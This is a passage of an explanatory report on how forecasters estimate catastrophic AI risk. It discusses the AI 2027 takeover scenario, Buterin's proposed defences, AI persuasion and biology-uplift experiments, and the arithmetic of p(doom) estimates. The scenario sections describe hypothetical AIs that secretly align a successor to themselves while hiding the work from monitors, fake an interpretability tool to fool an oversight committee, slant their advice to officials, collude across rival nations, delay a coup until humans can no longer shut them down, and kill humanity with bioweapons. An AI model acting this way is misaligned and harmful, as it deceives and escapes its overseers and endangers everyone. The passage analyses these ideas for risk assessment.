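This step demands great ability because Agent-4 has to control a new AI's goals, which the company's human researchers have failed to do, and hide the work from the people monitoring it. Kokotajlo and colleagues credit it with the skill of 200 top experts working for a month, and think it could probably find flaws that give it control of some of its own servers. When AXRP's host asked why Agent-4 would succeed where people had failed, Lifland answered that it does perhaps a thousand times as much thinking, adjusted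 for quality. He added that passing on its existing goals may be easier than instilling new ones.

Agent-5 then has to keep the committee's trust. It produces a tool for reading an AI's thoughts that gives the right answer in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. By December 2027, members of Congress, Cabinet officials and military leaders have access to Agent-5, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. It slants its advice and trades favours, but it mostly follows the rules.

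Kokotajlo and colleagues avoid assuming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. They write that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a "typical corporate lobbyist". That level of skill seems about right for the lobbying, because the committee already wants to believe that things are fine and China is only months behind. Agent-5 also has an advantage no lobbyist has had, since its 400,000 copies, running at 100 times human speed, could in theory do the work of 40 million advisers who are all on the same side. But political skill wouldn't be enough for the faked tool, which has to fool experts about how an AI works inside.

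In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while a Chinese AI makes the same argument about the US in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI does the planning and most regulations don't apply. Agent-5 gives human workers detailed instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

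That number is more plausible than it sounds. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the output of Tesla's Shanghai factory at about 750,000 vehicles a year, so 16 such factories would be enough. They compare the conversion to the one the United States made in the Second World War, only about five times faster.

The growth after 2028 is harder to believe. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that economic growth in the story speeds up by about one and a half orders of magnitude, which would cut the economy's doubling time from 20 years to about seven and a half months. At that rate, output would rise three- or fourfold between the end of 2028 and early 2030, to perhaps 4 million robots a month. Yet by early 2030 the robot economy in the story has filled all of its zones and large parts of the ocean, which would seem to require doubling every few weeks. Kokotajlo and colleagues think such speeds may be possible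 eventually, since some plants and insects reproduce that fast, but they don't explain how factories would reach them by 2029.

In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree to be replaced by a joint successor, Consensus-1, which serves the two AIs, though both governments believe it will serve everyone. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours of being triggered, and drones hunt down the survivors.

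| Link in the chain | Superhuman ability required | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself (November 2027) | AI research, done in secret | Numbers, speed, weak monitoring |
| Agent-5 keeps the committee's trust (November 2027) | Faking technical evidence | Fear of China, wishful thinking |
| Agent-5 advises most senior officials (from December 2027) | None | Numbers, speed, trust |
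| Robots build a separate economy (2028 to 2029) | Engineering and management | Materials, energy, waived regulations, human workers at first |
| The two AIs merge (2029) | Designing a successor that both accept | Shared interest in deceiving both governments |
| Consensus-1 attacks (mid-2030) | Biology | Defenders without an independent AI of their own |

Lifland thinks the last link would hold even without the bioweapon. Once misaligned AIs run everything and people defer to them, he thinks some method of killing people would work, and the bioweapon is just the example chosen for the story. If he is right, a critic who shows that this attack would fail has ruled out only one method, but could rule out all of them by breaking one of the links from 2027 that put the AIs in that position.

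### Why the AI waits

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup at the end of 2027, but in their scenario the attack comes two and a half years later. Lifland told AXRP that the AI delays out of caution. Attacking early is risky because people could still shut it down, and they have nuclear weapons. Colonising space a few years later would lose the AI only a tiny fraction of the resources it could ever reach. It therefore waits until its robots can maintain the power plants and chip factories without human help.

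By the same reasoning, Agent-4 stays inside the company at first. Most of the world's AI chips belong to a few companies, so an escaped copy would soon fall behind the AIs it left, and people might unite against it if they noticed. If it stays, it can gain influence over the company's decisions and then the government's. Lifland thinks the case for escaping is strongest for an AI that can't align its successor, because it's about to lose its position anyway.

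He admitted that the group hadn't thought much about the exact timing, and that the AI's state of mind could be slightly odd, since it would have to be very sure that people won't take back control but not sure enough that it could manage without them.

The story depends less on fast industrial growth if the AI is patient. If the robot economy takes ten years to build, Consensus-1 can wait, but its risk of losing control wouldn't stay negligible for that long. Over a decade, the government would change several times, and somebody might invent a reliable way to check an AI's goals. So slower industry helps people only if some of them are still suspicious and able to act, and in the story almost nobody is.

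### Buterin's objection

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts the scenario's capabilities for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today. The scenario has cancer and ageing cured by 2029, and he thinks a world that can do that should also have much better protection against disease by the time the AI attacks.

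Achieving the cures on Buterin's timeline would require far higher returns to intelligence than Amodei assumes. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and Buterin dates the cures to January 2029. At Amodei's tenfold pace, those 13 months would contain about 11 years of ordinary progress in biology, and few people would expect that much progress to end ageing. (Amodei's estimate is for a less capable AI, but much of the delay he describes comes from the time that cells and clinical trials take.) Someone who doubts the cures has less reason to expect either Buterin's most futuristic defences or the weapons.

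Buterin's less futuristic defences use technology that exists or is under development. He estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold, that telling infected people at once to quarantine could cut it threefold, and that a simple boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. Measles, among the most contagious diseases known, spreads from each case to about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would bring that number to about one or fewer and outbreaks would die out. But quarantine requires people to know they are infected, and the pathogens in *AI 2027* spread quietly. Without quarantine the reduction is only sixfold, and something as contagious as measles would keep spreading. The defence therefore depends heavily on another of his proposals, monitoring the environment for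 genetic sequences nobody has seen before.

These defences also fail if Consensus-1 can switch them off, so Buterin adds three conditions. Local authorities outside Consensus-1's control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must not be able to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

On hacking, he thinks defenders will have the advantage in the long run, because developers with good AI could find the flaws in their code before releasing it. He argues that if a vast number of superintelligent copies can't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, then superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario assumes. This is a good argument about the long run, but he concedes that in the short term an attacker who alone has a superintelligent bug finder will find lots of bugs. A takeoff of one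 or two years may fall entirely within that short term, since utilities and hospitals can take years to replace old software.

On persuasion, he wants people to have their own AI, running on their own devices, that warns them of manipulation. He admits it is unlikely that everyone will have one in time, but thinks it might be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and some company employees.

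Buterin argues that defences could deter an AI that already holds a strong position, since it may not risk an attack that could partly fail. Lifland's account of the AI's caution supports this, because an AI that cares so much about reliability should be relatively easy to deter, though it might also respond by quietly dismantling the defences before it attacks. Buterin doesn't claim that people would win. He expects that a full biological war would be extremely dangerous whatever people did, and he leaves mosquito-sized killer drones out of his argument about disease, though he doubts that they could bring a sudden clean victory.

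### Who has a loyal AI

The main answer Kokotajlo (2025) gives in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* is that in the race ending nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Buterin relies on the world's second-strongest AI to install sensors and air filters, but in that branch the second-strongest AI is Chinese and joins the plot. Companies would still make protective equipment, but their AIs would make sure it fails where it matters. A smaller company that discovered in 2028 how to build a loyal AI would be too late, and Agent-5 could hinder it with regulation.

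Davidson objected in the same discussion that sabotage would be hard to hide. The company's staff could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and compare its list with one by human experts. A glaring omission would look suspicious, and staff could train against it. Kokotajlo replied that if OpenAI's leaders really cared about preventing a concentration of power, they would be pioneering reforms to its governance, and outside experts could name the best ones. He argued that OpenAI's failure to do this causes no crisis because people disagree about what it ought to do. A superintelligence could likewise fund plenty of impressive safety projects and neglect the few that threaten its plans.

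The analogy works for the company Kokotajlo had been imagining, where the leaders trust the AI and a few employees are worried. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, answered that if all of the company's staff wanted these defences, they would have far more leverage over their AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a different situation.

They also disagreed about whether a rival with a loyal AI could catch up. Kokotajlo feared that an AI six months behind would lose. Davidson thought six months mattered little when building physical infrastructure takes years. The growth path matters here because, as Buterin explained in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, exponential growth preserves the ratio between a leader and a follower, while faster-than-exponential growth widens it. If software doubles in quality every three months, a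 company six months ahead always has software four times as good. If each doubling instead takes 0.71 times as long as the last, as when r is 2, the leader's software is about 6 times as good when the follower begins its own takeoff, and 34 times as good three months later.

That supports Kokotajlo's argument about hacking, where better software can win immediately. It is weaker support for his argument about air filters, because software that is 34 times better doesn't ventilate a building 34 times as fast, and a defender who has already installed the filters keeps them. Having several rival superintelligences would improve the odds that at least one is loyal, but Finnveden warned that if all of them are misaligned, they will probably cooperate against people and share the gains.

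Within the race branch, Kokotajlo has the stronger argument. By 2028 the misaligned AIs advise both governments and run much of industry, and Buterin's three conditions have all failed or are about to. But the argument depends on earlier steps that *AI 2027* assumes, so it does little to show that the real world would develop the same way. Buterin's simplest defences, such as filters and ultraviolet lamps, also don't need a loyal superintelligence. Ordinary companies could install them before 2028 without advanced AI. Kokotajlo accepts that longer timelines leave more room for such preparations. He also expects that a real conflict would be messier than the clean strike in the story, though still grim for humanity.

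Even when a good defence is possible, someone has to want it enough to pay for it in time. In the same discussion Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, asked why, if defence is supposed to keep pace with attack, nobody had built an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis. It's only one example, but it shows that Buterin's case has a gap here.

### Persuasion in experiments

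*AI 2027* depends on an AI that can persuade at least as well as a professional, and recent evidence supports this assumption. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. Most of the team works at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a person arguing for the position, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which positions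 to use, had paid time to research them and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after practicing for about eight hours with a tool that let them study the AI that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
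| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points, a larger estimated effect than any of the 275 human persuaders had. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. In a later experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

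The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, the estimated difference in persuasiveness between it and the coached debaters was zero, give or take about 1.7 points. This fits the claim that Agent-5's influence could rest on speed and numbers. A real lobbyist's AI would not be held to these limits, so it could still be more persuasive than a skilled human.

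Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The new results don't refute that, because neither changing one's mind about a policy nor giving to a children's charity has to go against one's interests. But they do make the prediction look less likely to hold. The experiments still differ greatly from the scenario, because each conversation had one persuader and nobody arguing the other side. A minister deciding whether to give an AI control over weapons would also hear from rivals, lawyers and generals, though their views would be less independent if they all consulted the same AI.

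### Biology on a computer and in a laboratory

In biology, the returns to intelligence can depend heavily on the kind of task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code on a computer, with or without access to AI chatbots. Access raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On one set of long virology questions, however, the chatbots made no difference.

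The gain mostly disappeared when novices had to physically do the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or with leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Between June and August 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, working alone on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. The main measure was success at the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

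There were too few successes for the main result to rule out a doubling or a halving of the success rate. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. It gave a best estimate of a success rate 1.4 times as high with chatbots, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The chatbot group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps more often than the other group did. So the chatbots probably helped a little. But both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, and on the hardest design work the chatbots often recommended the wrong materials.

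One would expect this kind of result from Amodei's list, since advice can't replace practised hands or make cells grow faster. It also bears on the part of *AI 2027* where Agent-5 directs unskilled workers through their phones, because the mid-2025 chatbots in the trial were poor at that sort of supervision. But some of the failures came from wrong advice or from novices who didn't know what to ask. Better models could fix both without any change in the physical work, and later models have far surpassed the ones tested. A superintelligence also wouldn't have to rely on novices. In the scenario, it has its own robots and laboratories by 2030, and until then it could hire experienced biologists who didn't know what they were working on.

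## How capability assumptions enter estimates of catastrophic risk

An estimate of catastrophic risk combines a view about how capable AI will become with a view about how dangerous it would be at that level. Nobody knows the level in advance, so a forecaster has to consider several and add up the risk from each:

total risk = sum over levels of P(AI peaks at the level in the period) × P(catastrophe | the level).

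The vertical bar means "given". The forecaster has to state a period because AI is more likely to reach a high level by 2100 than by 2035. AI "peaks" at the highest level it would reach in that period if no catastrophe interrupted its development. Without that condition, a disaster caused by moderately capable AI could end development and make that level look like the highest AI would have reached anyway. The conditional risk for a high level therefore includes catastrophes that could happen before AI reaches it.

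The conditional risk also depends on how quickly AI improves. If AI takes ten years to go from expert level to far beyond it, people will see more warnings, do more safety research and install more defences than if it takes one year.

### An invented example

Suppose a forecaster considers three levels that AI might reach in the next few decades. All the numbers are invented.

| Highest level reached | Probability | Risk of catastrophe at that level | Contribution to total |
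|---|---|---|---|
| Many copies of an expert-level AI | 0.5 | 2% | 1% |
| Modest ASI | 0.3 | 10% | 3% |
| Far beyond modest ASI | 0.2 | 30% | 6% |
| Total | 1 | | 10% |

More than half of the total risk comes from a capability level that AI has only a one-in-five chance of reaching. The forecaster could change the estimated danger at every level, which a slower path might halve, or change the probability that AI will get far beyond modest ASI.

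| Change to the example | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Halve the conditional risk at every level | 5% |
| Move 10 points of probability from "far beyond" to "expert-level" | 7.2% |
| Move all 20 points from "far beyond" to "expert-level" | 4.4% |
| Move 20 points from "expert-level" to "far beyond" | 15.6% |
| Halve the conditional risks and move 10 points down | 3.6% |

Moving one percentage point of probability from "far beyond" to "expert-level" lowers the total risk estimate by 0.28 points. Halving the conditional risks lowers it as much as moving about 18 of the 20 available points. In this example, the slower path lowers the estimate more than a moderate change of mind about how far AI will get, and about as much as ruling out the top level altogether.

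That result depends on how steeply risk rises with capability. If the risk at the top level were 90% instead of 30%, the total would be 22%, and moving 12.5 points would have the same effect as halving. If the risk were the same at every level, the total wouldn't depend on which level AI reached.

The last row of the table probably shows the most realistic slower path. If AI progresses slowly, it will probably also be less capable by the end of the period, so a change of pace usually affects both parts of the calculation.

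### How much difference pace makes

Slower development is safer only if safety research makes enough progress in the extra time. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, explains why using Bostrom's distinction between two hazards. "State hazard" is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and it accumulates with every month at that level. "Step hazard" is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. A lab that slows down therefore faces more months of state hazard and the same step hazard. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which a slower lab reaches each level with more safety knowledge but stays there longer.

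In these models, monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month over 18 months gives H = 0.18 and a probability of about 16%. If the same progress takes 36 months at the same hazard, the probability is about 30%. Taking twice as long is therefore safer only if the lab cuts its average monthly hazard by more than half.

Gan's numerical scenario covers the period from the automated coder to TED-AI, which takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of irreversibly losing control of AI. If the lab first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the same full-speed path up to a year late, the risk falls to 8%, even though AI reaches the same level of capability. The 8% figure assumes that safety research is just productive enough to keep the plan within the scenario's limits on hazard and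 delay. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers the 75% figure "for the sake of example", so it isn't a measurement either. The same example puts the risk at around 40% if regulators cap the risk each company may run while keeping the US ahead of China.

Ryan Greenblatt's estimates in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) show a similar spread, depending on how hard people try to prevent an AI takeover. He puts the risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The current bottleneck is political will not research* describes Plan A as a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. It reports his estimate as about 45% for Plan D, in which perhaps ten people at each company work on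 safety measures. Not all of the difference is due to pace, because the plans also differ in how much safety work people do each month. The AI Futures Project uses similar labels for its own plans, so the two figures of 75% may not be independent.

These are all judgements, and the 40% and 75% are only illustrations. But they suggest that pace and effort together could change the danger at a given level of capability by a factor of two to ten, more than the halving in the invented example.

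The two endings of *AI 2027* also reach superintelligence by different routes. In the slowdown ending, the company takes a few months to switch to a safer way of building AI, and people keep control. Lifland told AXRP that the group had tried to write a good ending that would still work if making AI safe took longer than two or three months, but had trouble finding realistic geopolitical assumptions that allowed that much time. With so little time, people can't be very confident that their fixes have worked, so the good ending needs some luck.

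### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to build a risk estimate from explicit parts. Carlsmith sets the required capability well below superintelligence. The systems he considers outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

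He then estimates the probability of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming for each that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
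| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He rounded his estimate of the risk to 5%, and in May 2022 he added a note that it had risen to more than 10%.

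Only the first of Carlsmith's six premises is about what people will be able to build; the others concern whether that capability leads to catastrophe. If people can build APS systems, the remaining five premises imply a risk of about 8%. If there are also strong incentives to build them, the risk is just under 10%. Even certainty about the first two premises therefore can't fully explain Carlsmith's revised estimate. The revision must also reflect more worry about the later premises, or about catastrophes that don't fit all six. He had already suggested adding a percentage point or two for such catastrophes.

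The speed at which capability rises affects the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises. Carlsmith expects early failures to act as warnings, and he thinks people might contain even a trillion-dollar failure, especially in a slow takeoff. If capability rises very fast, people have less time to learn from failures, and a lead of a few months becomes a larger advantage. Someone who raised the probability of the fifth premise from 40% to 80% for that reason would double the overall risk estimate.

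Carlsmith had little confidence in the exact numbers. Optimistic and pessimistic choices gave overall probabilities from about 1% to 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can also bias the result downward. People tend to be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, which lowers the result further with each premise added. They may also underestimate how much one bad development should raise the probability of the next. He tried a version with three premises and got 5% again, but conceded that he had been thinking in terms of the original six for a long time.

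Carlsmith's 5% estimate is out of date, but his method still works, and he invited readers to replace his 65% with their own forecast. A forecaster could also apply the method to AI less capable than his threshold. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could conceivably cause human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence.

### What surveys ask

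Surveys of AI researchers use a different capability level, "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance that HLMI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

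That figure assumes HLMI but doesn't specify how far or how fast AI advances beyond it. In the same survey, the median answer was a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. Half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. The 5% therefore came from a group that mostly expected gradual progress after HLMI, so someone who expects a one-year takeoff has little reason to adopt it.

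Later surveys in the series, run by the research group AI Impacts, also included a question that doesn't mention high-level machine intelligence. It asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent has to imagine the possible levels of AI capability, weigh them and report only the overall probability. In 2023, AI Impacts varied the wording between respondents. One version mentioned human inability to control advanced AI, and another asked about the next 100 years. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the share of respondents who put the risk at roughly 10% or more ranged from about 41% to 51% depending on the wording.

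AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and a mean of 18.3% for the general question. The mean is higher than the median because some respondents gave very high answers. Across all three versions of the question, 26% of respondents put the risk at 25% or more.

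The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. In 2024, 51% did. The median date for HLMI also became earlier, moving from 2047 to 2042. Since the general question sets no deadline, an earlier date should raise the answer only for people who think AI is more dangerous if it comes sooner.

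Only 10% of the researchers invited to the 2024 survey responded, and AI Impacts thinks the sample probably underrepresents people at the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which tracks the predictions of AI experts and experienced forecasters, counts an AI as AGI only if it is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2050 as the median year if they do. As with strict definitions of ASI, dangerous systems could arrive well before AI meets this definition. For catastrophe, the institute asks about an event caused by AI that kills at least 10% of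 the world's population, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

Other surveys record researchers' greatest concern, which is a poor measure of how likely they think extinction is. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% named a threat to human existence as their greatest concern, compared with 11% for malicious use. A researcher can put the risk of extinction at 10% and still worry most about something more likely and closer at hand.

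Researchers' opinions about the pace of AI progress may be shifting. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey disagreed about whether faster or slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people. The new result fits a belief that pace affects the danger, but it doesn't give a probability of catastrophe.

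### Superintelligence built with present methods

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that if labs build superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies, as International Business Times summarises it in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. They argue that AI capability has no ceiling at the human level, that goals instilled in training won't last once a system can rewrite itself, and that engineers can't inspect the plans of a neural network that was grown rather than designed.

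In the formula, Yudkowsky and Soares put the conditional risk for superintelligence close to 100%. Their book's title doesn't specify how likely anyone is to build it, or whether they would use present methods. Raising the risk at the top level of the invented example from 30% to 95% increases the total from 10% to 23%. If modest ASI also counts as superintelligence and carries the same risk, the total is about 49%. Two people could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about superintelligence and still reach totals that differ by a factor of two because they draw its lower boundary in different places.

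Soares also makes an unconditional prediction. He told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he thinks the death of everyone on Earth is "the most likely outcome". If that means a probability above 50%, he must also think dangerous superintelligence is more likely than not. Someone can agree with the book but reject this prediction, for example because they expect growth to stall or governments to intervene.

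The book's conditional claim is also limited to AI built with "present methods." If a slower path gave researchers time to develop a way of building AI whose goals they could check, the claim wouldn't apply to AI built that way.

Other warnings from 2026 give a probability and a deadline but no level of capability. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. We can't infer a view about superintelligence from such a number. If nearly all the risk comes from superintelligence, 10% could reflect a 50% chance that it arrives and a 20% risk if it does, or a 20% chance that it arrives and a 50% risk if it does.

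### Why the numbers aren't comparable

People often call such an estimate "p(doom)", short for the probability of doom. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a web page that collects these estimates, warns that they use different definitions of doom, time periods and conditions. The table lists the main estimates by date. Those from before 2025 are mostly useful as history.

| Source and date | Estimate | Event | Level or condition | Period |
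|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2016 survey | 5% (median) | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | HLMI exists | None |
| Carlsmith, 2021 and 2022 | 5%, later over 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | None (the 65% chance of APS systems is included) | To 2070 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 survey, in Portfolio | 5% (median) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | None |
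| AI Impacts, December 2024 survey, in Portfolio | 10% (median), 18.3% (mean) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | None |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Near certainty | Everyone dies | Superintelligence built with present methods | None |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 7% to 75% | AI takeover | Depends on effort and slowdown | Not specified |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 (illustrative) | 75%, or 40% with regulation | Irreversible AI takeover | Progress from automated coder to TED-AI | 18 months at full speed |
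| Hubinger, 2026, in Scripps News | Over 10% | Extinction | None | Ten years |
| Hinton, 2026, in International Business Times | 10% | AI kills all humans | None | Ten years |

The events these estimates cover differ enormously in size. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years, unless developers introduce more safeguards. They defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. By Carlsmith's figures, Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, so a single disaster on that scale would qualify. Hinton also said 10%, but his estimate was for the death of more than eight billion people.

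Even the word "takeover" is hard to define. The AI Futures Project notes that one could date a takeover from when a company's chief executive can no longer switch off its data centre, or from when more than a billion people are dead. The second threshold is easier to agree on, but governments may have lost the power to intervene long before then.

Extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment are also different outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against multiplying their probabilities to get the risk of an existential catastrophe, because the outcomes aren't necessarily independent. Adding the probabilities can overstate the risk. If a forecaster gives 4% to extinction, 3% to collapse and 6% to disempowerment, the chance of at least one is between 6% and 13%, depending on how much the outcomes overlap.

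Equal risk estimates can imply very different annual risks if they cover different periods. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year. Carlsmith's later figure of 10%, spread evenly over the 48 years from 2022 to 2070, is about 0.2% a year. These averages are only illustrative, since most of the risk would come in the years when AI reaches dangerous levels of capability.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, and her objection has some force against all of these total risk estimates. If humanity survives the next ten years, that won't show whether an estimate of 10% was right. Some components of the estimates are easier to check, because forecasts of when AI will reach a defined level can turn out right or wrong, and experiments can test some of the abilities and safeguards that the conditional risk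 depends on.

### Disagreement about the level and about the danger

We can find out why two people disagree about the total by asking each of them for both parts of the calculation and then swapping one part. Suppose a second forecaster gives the three levels in the invented example probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and thinks each level is twice as dangerous as the first forecaster does, with risks of 4%, 20% and 60%. The second forecaster's total is about 37%, compared with the first forecaster's 10%.

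The total is 20% with the original level probabilities and the second forecaster's conditional risks, and 18% with the second forecaster's level probabilities and the original conditional risks. The two disagreements are therefore about equally important, and their effects multiply to produce the nearly fourfold gap. If the forecasters resolved only one of them, their estimates would still be far apart.

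Disputes about catastrophic risk are often mostly about one part of the estimate, such as the level of capability AI will reach or the danger at a given level. Thorstad doubts that AI will get far beyond human intelligence quickly, so his main disagreement with forecasters of a fast takeoff is about the level. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, emphasises how hard it is to turn a design into a working virus. He told Scripps News that it is like building with Legos without instructions, and that one piece out of place can make the whole thing collapse. His argument is about the danger at a given level, so it could be right even if superintelligence arrives next year. Answering the two objections would take different evidence, such as data on the returns to AI research for Thorstad's and a laboratory trial for Xing's.

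When a risk estimate covers only a short period, a disagreement about timing can look like one about danger. Suppose two people agree that superintelligence would carry a 40% risk of catastrophe and that less capable AI would carry almost none. One thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and the other thinks the chance is 5%. Their estimates of catastrophic risk over the next decade would be about 20% and 2%, which makes the second person seem much less afraid of superintelligence.

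People who agree on the total risk may still disagree about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. One person may be almost sure that superintelligence will arrive this century and think it would have a 10% chance of killing everyone. Another may think it has only a 10% chance of arriving but would almost certainly kill everyone. Both would answer about 10% in a survey. If superintelligence then arrived, the first person's estimate would stay near 10%, while the second person's would rise to nearly 100%.

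## When a conservative assumption gives a lower bound on risk

Some forecasters assume something modest about AI, such as that it never becomes smarter than people, so that they don't have to guess how dangerous a far superhuman AI would be. They argue that the true risk is at least as high as the risk under that assumption, which makes their estimate a lower bound if the stated assumptions hold. This approach can appeal to people who doubt that superintelligence is possible. But forecasters call several kinds of assumption "conservative", and some of them don't give a lower bound.

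### Three meanings of "conservative"

A forecaster may call an assumption conservative because it makes growth slower. Kokotajlo and Lifland hold training compute fixed in their takeoff forecast, although companies keep adding chips. More chips would bring each milestone sooner, so this assumption slows the takeoff they forecast. Genewein and colleagues also assume slower growth when they round the yearly increase in effective compute down from 11.25 times to 10. Over ten years, the unrounded rate gives a total about three times as large as the rounded one (1.125¹⁰ is 3.2).

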